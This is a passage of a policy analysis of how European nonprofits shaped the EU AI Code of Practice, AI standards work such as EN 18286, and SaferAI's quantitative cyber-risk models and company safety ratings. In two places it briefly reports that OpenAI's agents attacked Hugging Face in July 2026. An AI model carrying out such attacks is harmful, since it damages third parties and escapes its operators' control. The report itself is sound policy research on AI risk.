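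The wording that best matches Pour Demain's claim entered the text in December 2024. Tlaie and Farrell's paper came out three months later, so it could not have caused the change. The policy brief may have come out early enough, but OpenMined's summary of it has no date. The chairs had also asked in November how deep access should go, and other respondents may well have given the same answer.

The March paper appeared in time for the last round of comments, but the clause then moved in the opposite direction. At least one lobbying submission that spring asked the chairs to replace the emphasis on grey- and white-box access with something more flexible, and the final text no longer says what kind of access an evaluator should get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not specify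 what "appropriate" means in practice. It adds that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. Tlaie worked at Pour Demain by then, so one of the group's own researchers described the clause as unfinished before the advert listed it among the group's achievements.

The final text's rules for monitoring a model after release include something close to what Pour Demain wanted. Companies must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced model versions, including versions with minimal safeguards, so evaluators can find out what a model would do if its safeguards failed. However, testing such a version through an ordinary interface is still black-box testing. Evaluators may normally publish within 30 business days, whereas the second draft had suggested a 60-day notice period.

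Other participants also thought the result did not go far enough. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* called for later versions to include more detailed guidance on outside evaluation and robust "safe harbour" rules for evaluators, meaning promises not to take action against people who test in good faith.

Pour Demain argued for deeper access, and for a while the drafts moved toward its position. There is no public evidence that it caused the change, and the most specific wording was later dropped.

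### Serious incident reporting

Pour Demain makes the same claim about serious-incident reporting, but no proposal by the group on this subject is publicly known. The drafts therefore show only how the clause developed.

The basic duty to report serious incidents comes from Article 55 of the Act, not from comments on the Code. The first draft would have required companies to report serious incidents and near misses "without undue delay", but the chairs had not yet settled on a definition of a serious incident. In the second draft, they adopted the Act's definition and listed eight things a report should contain, including a root cause analysis. Companies were now only encouraged to report near misses. They were to keep their records for at least 12 months.

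The final text is stricter. According to Papadatos, companies must file a first report within two to 15 days, depending on how serious the incident is, and follow up until they have resolved it. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a serious incident. Companies must keep the reports for at least five years.

The chairs replaced "without undue delay" with a number of days, either at someone's urging or on their own initiative. They explained the December changes by saying that respondents had liked the commitment but wanted to know what counted as an incident and how to report it. Pour Demain may have been one of these respondents. A dated submission proposing deadlines would make its claim much stronger.

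The advert also mentions "enforcement provisions". It is unclear what this refers to, because the AI Office's powers and the fines are in the Act, and the Code is voluntary.

### CeSIA's recommendations

Segerie writes in his CV that he contributed to all three rounds of the Code and that the final draft includes recommendations "verbatim". Checking the second claim would require comparing CeSIA's wording with the Code's, but he does not quote any of the recommendations, and CeSIA's submissions are not known to be public. "Final draft" could mean either the third draft or the text of July 2025.

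CeSIA may have influenced the rule on when a company must stop, since it later made red lines one of its main subjects, but nothing in the drafts connects it to the changes in that rule. The first draft required a company to state the conditions under which it would not proceed with a model, but then allowed it to justify going ahead with a cost-benefit analysis. The second draft removed that option, and a company that had stopped could resume only once it had added safeguards and shown that the risk was acceptable. The final text likewise lets a company proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. CeSIA would surely have approved of these changes, but so would most of the other safety groups.

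In the second draft, the chairs added a box after most commitments to explain what they had changed and why. The boxes refer to "providers", "respondents" or "stakeholder groups", and never to a particular organisation, so they don't show what each group contributed.

These groups work closely together, so a sentence that appears in both a group's submission and the Code would still leave some doubt about who contributed it. Papadatos, for instance, thanked Tlaie and Campos for comments on his article about the Code. If several groups submitted the same agreed sentence, each could honestly say that the chairs had adopted its words.

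The groups' claims may still be true, and they probably had some effect on the Code. The chairs said that feedback on the first draft had led to "substantial changes", and these groups were among the few participants with relevant expertise. But the evidence for any particular effect comes from the groups' own statements in a job advert and a CV, which tend to present achievements favourably. The groups could easily strengthen this evidence by publishing their dated submissions.

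### Pressure from companies and access to the chairs

Companies could reach the chairs more easily than nonprofits could. The chairs held workshops for model providers, more than ten by Campos's count, because providers know their own systems and would have to carry out the measures. Civil society groups complained that the workshops gave companies better access to the people writing the rules.

According to the European Commission's March 2025 announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, all participants could join the working group discussions, and providers and member states would get dedicated workshops. The chairs also planned to invite civil society organisations and companies that build on the models to additional workshops, but by then they had already written three of the Code's four versions. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute,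 a British research institute, said in response to the third draft that the Code should properly reflect the interests of people who use AI products or are subject to them.

Companies' wishes are best documented on outside evaluation. After the first draft, providers told the chairs that there were still too few qualified evaluators, that the commitment could turn into a system of official approval before release, and that such assessments might be unnecessary and onerous. Some respondents wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted stricter rules. The chairs responded with the conditions in the second draft. They also clarified that a company could disagree with its assessors' recommendations and did not have to submit the results before releasing the model.

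The objections continued in 2025. Technology industry bodies said that "serious issues remain" and called the external risk assessments "burdensome", apparently in response to the third draft, according to *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* by the law firm Slaughter and May. Papadatos reports that the US government also pushed back against the Code, and that 46 technology chief executives asked in a letter for a two-year pause on the duties for general-purpose models.

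The companies lost on the main points. The Commission did not pause the duties, and outside evaluation stayed in the Code as a requirement. They did better on the details, as the numerical targets disappeared and the wording on access became vaguer. According to the third draft, the chairs had sharpened the commitments on reporting in place of the targets. Crediting these changes to company lobbying would require dated proof, just as crediting Pour Demain with influence would.

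As a last form of pressure, companies could refuse to sign the code. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, according to Khayat's *AI Act a look back at the controversial publication*. xAI signed only one of the three chapters, according to Kris Yotam's wiki.

### Work on the Code since July 2025

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to show compliance. On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields match the information required by the Code's clause on incident reporting, which the chairs expanded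 between drafts.

The drafts also provided for the AI Office to review the Code regularly and encourage updates, but the groups may not have to wait for a new version. Many of the Code's measures call for "state-of-the-art" methods, and Campos expected the AI Office to update the meaning of that term from time to time. A nonprofit that publishes a better evaluation or a better way to estimate risk could therefore change what companies have to do, even if the Code's text stays the same. So could a clearer definition of "appropriate" access, a term that Charnock and colleagues were trying to make more precise six months after the chairs had finished.

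In March 2026, CeSIA and FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, also held a workshop in London with representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers, according to Segerie. Participants compared the companies' risk thresholds and discussed how to bring them closer together. The Code lets each company set its own thresholds, so any agreement among the companies would fill one of the gaps Papadatos had complained about.

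## Writing technical standards for AI

The Code of Practice took less than a year to write. A European standard can take several years, but a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law, so a regulator who thinks otherwise has to prove it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, states that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

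### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2022), in *Standard Setting*, a guide last updated in July 2025, divide the process into six steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular parts of a law and sets a delivery date.
2. Experts in a working group, in this case part of JTC 21, write a draft. They have to agree unanimously, or at least reach a consensus, before it can move on.
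3. In the "enquiry", national standards bodies vote on the complete draft and send in comments from their countries. These often conflict, and the working group looks for a compromise or rejects some of them.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote. A "no" can send the text back for redrafting.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for sale.
6. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the Act, and then cites it in the Official Journal.

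The only AI Act standard known to have completed all six is EN 18286, which sets out the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs. It went to enquiry in October 2025, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) called it the first harmonised standard for the Act, but the presumption of conformity depended on the citation. The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

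CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that an AI standard can now skip the formal vote if its enquiry goes well, with comments held until the next version. EN 18286 seems to have had its formal vote anyway. When a standard does skip the vote, a nonprofit that only comments during the enquiry can't change the text that companies first use, and would need someone in the working group to do so.

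European Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft the standards. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission said that seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's regulation and compliance unit. They check that a draft fits the Act, but the experts decide its technical content and the Commission has no power to rewrite it.

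### How a nonprofit gets a seat

A nonprofit's employee normally joins a JTC 21 working group through a national standards body, such as AFNOR in France or DIN in Germany. The nonprofit joins a national committee, which typically charges a fee, and the committee can then appoint the employee to the working group. ISO, the international standards organisation, also relies on national bodies. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, tells people who want to join ISO's AI committee to contact their national body. MLCommons also invites them to work on its own benchmarks, which feed into standards without going through the formal ISO process.

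The other way to take part is through a European organisation that represents small companies, trade unions, consumers or environmental interests. Some of these organisations can participate without joining a national committee, and receive some EU funding for this work. One of them, the consumer body ANEC, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). A nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, so its staff will usually need to go through a national body.

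The time required is probably a greater burden than the fee. CEN and CENELEC don't pay the experts, and by default nobody reimburses their travel. Work on the risk management standard began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, and the draft was ready for enquiry in May 2026. An expert who gave it one day a week would have spent about 100 working days on it by then, which is a lot for an organisation with five known staff.

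The EU programme StandICT has given more than 900 standards experts a total of over €7 million, according to the European Commission. This is roughly €8,000 per expert, enough for travel and a few weeks of work but not for a salary. The Commission said that the next funding call would focus on AI.

Experts must also work for the benefit of Europe as a whole, even if their employer would prefer something else, and keep discussions and working drafts confidential. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body. This confidentiality makes claims of influence on the standards even harder to check than claims about the Code, whose successive drafts were public.

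### Turning a legal duty into a testable sentence

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, including a strategy for complying with the law. A company could claim to meet this requirement with a one-page statement that it intends to comply.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, part of which iTeh Standards has put online, is more specific. It requires the strategy to cover at least five things: the quality management system itself, the Act's essential requirements (such as human oversight and cybersecurity), monitoring after release, serious incidents, and data management. Each of the last four refers to another clause that gives details. The strategy also "shall be available as documented information", so an auditor can ask for the document, see whether all five parts are there, and check the last four against the clauses they refer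 to.

The wording matters because some verbs have fixed meanings in standards. For example, the drafters used the Act's definition of an AI system but changed "may" to "can" to follow these conventions.

A clause like this makes it easy to check whether a strategy exists and is complete, but assessing its quality still requires judgement.

### James Gealy's work on two standards

SaferAI's James Gealy worked in the American and European space industries for fifteen years before moving to AI. AI Standards Hub and Z/Yen's interview announcement, *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*, both report that he co-edits the European risk management standard and edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, the specification on testing language models. There is little reason to doubt this, since other committee members could easily contradict a false claim, but both descriptions may come from Gealy himself,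 and the public drafts and listings name committees rather than people.

The European document is the draft standard prEN 18228. The enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has about 70 pages, of which about 15 contain only definitions. It covers much the same cycle as the Code, from identifying hazards to monitoring the system after release. But it addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from an AI system with a particular purpose, rather than the systemic risks of general-purpose models.

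Article 9 of the Act requires the remaining risk to be "judged to be acceptable". The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for this but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Pouget and colleagues explain that AI systems are too varied and too new for a standard to set such levels. A food standard can limit lead in parts per million because laboratories can measure it and the industry has long experience with the products. Papadatos had listed the same gap in the Code, and the standard that his SaferAI colleague helps to lead will probably share it.

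The draft was still in enquiry in autumn 2026. Germany's comment period ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The working group then has to deal with the comments from all the national bodies. As co-leader, Gealy presumably has to find wording acceptable to countries that want opposite things, or decide with his colleagues which comments to reject at the risk of a "no" vote. They can also leave out material that remains disputed, but then the standard may no longer cover everything the Commission asked for.

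The ISO document is at a much earlier stage. ISS's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute, shows it as a new proposal in June 2025. A year later, ISO listed it as an approved project for which a working group had prepared a draft. The document is meant to explain how to assess the quality and safety of generative AI systems, including by red-teaming, and how to interpret and document the results. These assessments are closer to the evaluations that the Code requires than anything in prEN 18228.

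However, the ISO scope is limited to systems that take text prompts and produce text, so it may not cover agents that act on other computers, like those that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Gealy also leads a preliminary ISO project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications, which could be broader.

### AI Standards Lab's catalogue

A group can also help standards writers without having a seat on their committee. AI Standards Lab, where Pouget's co-author Koen Holtman works, did this with *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue for general-purpose AI. It lists risk sources, which are things that can lead to harm, and risk management measures, which are things a provider can do about them. Each entry has a description and, where useful, examples.

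The catalogue draws on the research literature and is meant to capture a significant part of the state of the art. Each entry is written to make sense on its own and not to depend on a particular law. The catalogue avoids text under other people's copyright and is released under a public domain licence, so people drafting standards can copy entries word for word. They can't simply paste in passages from journal articles, because standards bodies sell their documents.

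Such entries would fit well in an annex like the one in prEN 18228, which lists examples of hazards and the harms they can lead to. Pouget and colleagues also suggest that standards could include checklists of risks that a competent developer should know about. A drafter could start from the catalogue, delete what does not apply to the systems in question, and turn some of the measures into requirements.

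Some entries in the catalogue would not qualify as "state of the art". According to prEN 18228, the term means generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include the latest experimental research. Many methods for making general-purpose models safer are recent, so a committee could reject a promising measure because too few companies use it. The catalogue saves drafters from searching the literature, but they still have to persuade the rest of the group. There is no public evidence that JTC 21 has adopted any of the catalogue's text.

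### Company and nonprofit delegates

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that AI standard-setting was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". The Commission had told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts work for, so it could not confirm or refute this with a count. CEN and CENELEC do have to report to the Commission every six months on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part.

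The complaint is plausible even without a count, because unpaid work favours employers who can spare people for it. A multinational can also join committees in several countries, whereas a Paris nonprofit with a handful of staff will struggle to keep up with one. JTC 21 has a task group for attracting new participants, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, but the group doesn't pay their salaries.

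The working group needs consensus on drafts, so numbers matter less there than in a vote. One well-prepared expert can delay a bad clause or supply the wording for a good one. However, large companies can also use the consensus rule to block clauses, and they can send different specialists to meetings on different subjects. SaferAI has Gealy and, if it has filled its vacancy, a standards researcher.

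### Missed deadlines and general-purpose models

The Commission wanted the standards by 30 April 2025, then amended its request to move the date to 31 August 2025. JTC 21 missed both dates. For example, the standard on logging (the records a system keeps of its own operation) was due to go to enquiry in February 2025 but did not go until May 2026. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the standard's publication date.

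Under the amended Act, the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028. The postponement to these dates has made the timetable possible, but it is still tight. EN 18286 appeared in the Official Journal about three months after its adoption. If the logging standard takes as long after publication, companies will then have about three months before the first of these dates, whereas Pouget and colleagues considered a year desirable.

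For the groups in Paris and Brussels, the bigger problem is that the Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. Even if JTC 21 finishes everything on time, there will be no harmonised standard for the systemic risks of general-purpose models. A small group that cares mainly about these risks could reasonably choose to work on the Code or on evaluations instead.

There is still a good case for taking part. The Commission may later request standards for other parts of the Act. If it requests them for general-purpose models, people who already know the procedure and the other delegates will have an advantage, and the committee will probably start from terms and methods it has already agreed on. The Digital Omnibus also requires the Commission to request further standards, building on the AI Act's harmonised standards, for companies that have to follow both the AI Act and product safety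 law. A definition that Gealy and his colleagues settle now could therefore appear in several later documents.

ISO work could also shape European standards, which can adopt international ones in full. The Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit the Act. It ordered a separate quality management standard because the goals and definitions in ISO's existing one, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the Act's. TS 42119-8 could have the same problem, but an editor who also works on the European text is well placed to notice a mismatch early.

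## Risk models, company ratings and policy research

The Code of Practice calls for companies to model their systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define that term. Experts don't agree on a definition either, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026). The paper compares two leading proposals, one of them from SaferAI. SaferAI staff co-wrote the paper, so "leading" is partly their own judgment, but only a few publications cover the subject.

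### How SaferAI builds a risk model

AI companies usually test what a model can do and add safeguards when it passes a threshold. How much harm to expect also depends on who wants to misuse the model, how well the victims protect themselves and how much an attack costs them, which these tests don't measure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that risk models are meant to estimate this harm.

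Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a six-step procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They intend it for all four threats the Code lists, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

The modellers first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack, then removing combinations that are unrealistic, rare or nearly identical to others. In their example, they reduced 560 combinations to nine cyberattack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

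They then divide each scenario into four parts: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm it does. The chance of success depends on several stages, which the modellers take from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics. Narrow stages are easier to estimate and to match with a test of an AI model. But two experts may imagine different ways of getting through the same narrow stage, so their combined estimates may not match any attack that could happen.

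The third step is the "baseline", an estimate of every part for attackers who get no useful help from AI. The modellers base it on past incidents and statistics, and an outside expert reviews it. To test whether reviewers check the figures, SaferAI falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. A single test on one person proves little, but other modellers could easily copy it.

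Next, the modellers look for a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that no AI model has yet mastered and whose tasks they can rank by difficulty. For the cyber scenarios, they considered about two dozen and kept two, each with 40 tasks. Cybench consists of exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities. Some of the scenarios begin with a deceptive message, but neither benchmark measures how well a model deceives people, so estimates for those stages rely on technical tasks that are only loosely related.

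Experts then estimate how AI changes each part. SaferAI shows them a benchmark task and in effect asks how likely an attacker is to get through this stage using a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. "Reliably" means more than nine times out of ten. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and answer again. Each answer includes a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between them. One scenario with ten quantities to estimate and five benchmark tasks requires 50 such answers per round, and a whole scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

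In the last step, a computer combines all the answers by simulation.

### An example with invented figures

All the figures in this example are invented. An attack must pass three stages, and each percentage assumes the attacker has passed the previous one.

| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 25 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 12 |
| Chance of passing stage 1 | 50% | 60% |
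| Chance of passing stage 2 | 40% | 40% |
| Chance of passing stage 3 | 25% | 50% |
| Overall chance of success | 5% | 12% |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 36 |
| Harm per successful attack | €200,000 | €250,000 |
| Expected harm per year | €2 million | €9 million |

The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at the three stages, for example 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.05. AI multiplies the number of attempts by 1.5, the chance of success by 2.4 and the harm per attack by 1.25, which makes the expected harm 4.5 times as high. The increase at stage 3 alone doubles the risk, so a defender with a small budget should probably start there.

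At some stages, an attacker can try more than one route. If two independent routes have a 30 percent and a 20 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44 percent.

These figures are uncertain, so SaferAI fits a probability curve to each expert's range. The computer picks an expert at random, draws one value for every quantity from that expert's curves, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times. The result is a spread of possible annual losses, which shows, for example, the chance that they will exceed €10 million.

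Suppose a second expert agrees with everything in the table except stage 3, which she puts at 30 percent. Her figures give an expected harm of €5.4 million. If both experts are fairly confident, the simulation's results cluster around €5.4 million and €9 million, and the average is €7.2 million, which neither expert believes.

The calculation can also go wrong when quantities rise and fall together. Suppose AI is equally likely to help hardly at all, with 200 attempts and a 5 percent success rate, or to help a lot, with 400 attempts and a 19 percent success rate. The first case gives 10 successful attacks and the second gives 76, for an average of 43. The table gives 36, even though it uses the same average number of attempts, 300, and the same average success rate, 12 percent.

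More people will probably attempt an attack that is more likely to succeed, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out this connection. Drawing all the values from one expert at a time captures some of it, because an expert who expects many attempts may also expect many successes. Modelling every connection would be a lot of work because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, five quantities have ten possible pairwise connections and ten quantities have 45.

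### A pilot study

SaferAI first tested the expert estimates on a single stage of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates and uses malware. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe the pilot in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They invited twenty specialists to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted, seven answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

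In another study, professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25 percent. The experts thought the AI models of the time would raise it to between 30 and 35 percent. Their estimate for a model that could solve even the hardest Cybench tasks was 40 to 65 percent.

The organisers had divided the experts into two groups, and much of this wide range came from disagreement between them. On the fourth of the five tasks, the final estimates were 55, 60 and 60 percent in one group and 33 and 33 percent in the other. The average was 48 percent, but no expert gave a figure close to that. The first group believed that many criminals have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model that can solve hard technical problems. The second group thought that competition exercises are too tidy to be good evidence about real attacks, in which many problems are connected.

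The discussions may have widened the gap. One expert in the more worried group moved from 40 to 55 percent after talking to the others, but the study's design can't show whether the expert heard a good argument or simply followed the group. The pilot did identify a specific question on which the experts disagreed, but more exercises of the same type would not settle it. The authors recommend "uplift studies", in which people attempt a task with and without AI.

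### Results for nine cyberattack scenarios

In December 2025 SaferAI published results for all nine scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that they approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine agreed to take part. Eight of the twenty authors gave SaferAI as their affiliation, which suggests a larger research team than the five people with public profiles, though some of the eight may not have been employees.

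The nine experts estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the others, the authors had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values. The model also estimated the ransomware scenario so the authors could compare its estimates with the human experts'.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher when attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025 than when they had none. The estimated risk increased the most for phishing by amateurs. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical AI model that could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single part of the risk models accounted for the increases, and AI did not consistently help either the weakest or the strongest attackers more.

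The comparison between human and simulated experts gives reason to doubt the size of these effects. The language model's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. Eight of the nine scenarios had only simulated experts, so their results may well be too low. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on how to test simulated expert panels, mentions an earlier study in which language models' ratings tended to be more positive than people's, so the error may not always go in the same direction.

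In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts thought that current tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the decrease came from the way SaferAI turns a range into an average. For quantities, the average is (a + 4m + b) / 6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the ends of the fitted curve. With invented values of 10 for a, 20 for m and 60 for b, the average is 25. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of 20 but gives a narrower curve from 15 to 25, the average falls to 20, and the risk appears to drop by a fifth. The paper lists this as one of the causes of the decrease, because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline.

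The human experts' estimates also had problems. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer for every task. An expert who disagrees with everyone else should normally give a wide range. The correlation between an expert's distance from the group and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were probably too sure of themselves.

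The risk models also leave out defenders who improve their protection in response to AI, and they assume that attackers can get round an AI model's safeguards. Both simplifications raise the estimates. But the method probably underestimates rare, extremely costly attacks, so it is unclear whether the totals are too high or too low.

### Are the numbers falsely precise?

Multiplying ten guesses produces a dollar figure that looks like a measurement. A reader who sees only that figure may not realise that it depends on nine volunteers or on a language model playing five roles. The ranges don't fully solve this problem, because they show how uncertain the experts feel, not how often such experts are right.

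SaferAI accepts much of this. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They still think numbers are better than words. Almost any outcome would fit a company's claim that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks, but if the company predicts a tenfold increase and the damage stays flat, its risk model needs a review. Experts can also use numbers to see exactly where they disagree, as happened in the pilot.

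This is a good argument against going back to vague words, but it only holds if someone eventually compares the predictions with what happens. That is difficult for cyberattacks because victims often keep them secret and sources disagree widely about the damage. AI models and attackers' habits also change at the same time, so it is hard to say what caused an increase. Jackson and colleagues add that it will become harder to find attacks carried out without AI, so future risk models may have no reliable baseline.

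SaferAI's researchers would like to publish predictions before an uplift study begins and then compare them with the results. This would be much better evidence than another round of expert estimates, though it could test only some of the stages, since nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's espionage operation. If the ransomware results are right, the number of attacks per criminal group should rise enough for security companies to notice once AI models master BountyBench.

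The authors often compare AI with nuclear power and aviation, where quantitative methods took decades to mature. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, whereas a general-purpose AI model can fail or be misused in ways that nobody has thought of. SaferAI makes this problem worse by favouring attacks that have happened before when it selects scenarios. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues defended this choice by saying that entirely new scenarios, such as attacks by an AI agent, were likely to be a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Seven months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. None of the nine scenarios covers that incident, although one incident doesn't show that such attacks are a large part of the total risk.

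For now, a regulator could reasonably use these risk models to decide which stage of an attack to study next, or to ask a company why its estimate for one stage differs from everyone else's. Using the total risk estimates to decide whether a company may release an AI model would be premature.

### The alternative with a larger causal network

The other proposal Jackson and colleagues discuss is also from a team Jackson led. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which each element has a probability that depends on the elements leading to it. SaferAI uses such networks too, but simplifies them so that each stage of an attack depends mainly on the previous one. Jackson's version covers a whole threat, including the defences, and calculates the chance that the harm crosses a limit. Crossing that limit could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment.

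A Bayesian network addresses two weaknesses of SaferAI's method, which leaves out defenders and the connections between quantities, but it requires many more estimates. An element with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of those causes. A standard Bayesian network also can't represent a loop, such as attackers adapting to a new defence and the defence then changing in response.

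The AI Office could receive a scenario model from one company and a large causal network from another, and would have no simple way to compare them. Twenty-two experts discussed such questions at the workshop that led to the paper. They broadly agreed that developers should tailor benchmarks to particular risk scenarios, and considered better standards for reporting test results a useful early step.

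### SaferAI's company ratings

SaferAI also rates companies' safety frameworks. Its July 2025 ratings used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). A company scored 0 percent on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject, and 100 percent if it had taken exemplary measures.

SaferAI scored Anthropic highest at 35 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33, Meta at 22, Google DeepMind at 20 and xAI at 18. It rated none of them better than "weak". Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both scored higher in October 2024. A score can fall because a framework has become weaker or because the rater has become stricter, so scores from different editions may not be directly comparable.

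Small differences between companies probably don't mean much either. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising a company's score from 0 to 100 percent on two of them would add about three points, enough to put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. The gap between these two companies and the other three is harder to dismiss. Since the ratings draw on the companies' own documents, they are better evidence of what a company has promised than of what its staff do.

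Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a more recent ranking, covers more than risk management. It ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader evaluations and its work with outside testers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place overall, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Three companies received failing grades: xAI, China's DeepSeek, and Mistral. Mistral came last, although it is the leading AI company in Europe, which has the strictest AI law. xAI also did badly in SaferAI's ranking, but the two rankings use different methods, so comparing them can't show whether any company's SaferAI score would have changed.

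If SaferAI rates the framework that it helped G42 write, it will partly be grading its own work. Even a well-meaning rater may find its own advice unusually convincing, and other companies may conclude that hiring SaferAI can improve their score. Financial auditors face the same problem when they sell advice to the companies they audit.

There are also weaker connections. Fabien Roger, who was at Anthropic when he advised CeSIA, reviewed the pilot study for SaferAI. There is no sign that this affected Anthropic's score, which fell in the next edition. But SaferAI could prevent suspicion by listing any advice, payment or close working relationship next to each score, and by asking outsiders to rate the companies it has advised.

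The ratings also give companies a reason to adopt SaferAI's ideas. This is useful if the ideas are good, but it means a high score partly measures agreement with SaferAI. Regulators who read the ratings should decide which of the individual criteria the law requires.

### CeSIA's textbook and red lines

CeSIA's textbook, the AI Safety Atlas, collects existing knowledge for students and newcomers, while SaferAI's papers are meant to give specialists new estimates. The textbook is therefore likely to influence regulation slowly and indirectly, through readers who later work for a company, a nonprofit or the AI Office. CeSIA also tests the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing language models.

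Its work on international red lines has a more immediate political aim. Segerie helps lead the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign for clear and verifiable limits. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. These treaties prohibit a weapon outright rather than requiring each country to calculate how much harm its own stockpile might do.

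A ban avoids many of the problems with probabilities, but someone still has to decide when a company has broken it. Companies' frameworks often describe the help an AI model might give someone making a biological weapon with phrases such as "meaningful uplift", and two honest evaluators could easily disagree about whether a model provides it. California's law on advanced AI is more specific, defining a catastrophic risk partly by whether the possible event would cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

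Such a figure specifies how large a disaster has to be, but not how unlikely it must be before a company can go ahead. A red line that included a probability would need a risk model, with all the difficulties that SaferAI has found. Touzet and colleagues propose that companies be required to guarantee that certain events can't happen and to estimate probabilities for the rest. The guarantees would be hard to give for today's AI models, because developers can't fully explain how these models reach their decisions.

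Some red lines don't require an estimate. If a rule forbids a particular use of AI, for instance, an inspector can look for evidence that someone has used it that way. Rules about what an AI model might be able to do are harder to enforce, because when a test doesn't find a capability, the tester may just not have tried hard enough. If CeSIA wants verifiable limits, its proposals will probably have to treat these two kinds of rule differently.

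### The Centre for Future Generations' policy research

The Centre for Future Generations examined what institutions and policies Europe would need if AI became much more powerful. Its case for a publicly funded "CERN for AI" depends heavily on the comparison with particle physics. Physicists share equipment that most of their countries could not afford alone, and the computers needed for advanced AI may also be too expensive for most countries to buy alone. But advanced AI has far more commercial and military value than particle physics, so governments may be less willing to share the results.

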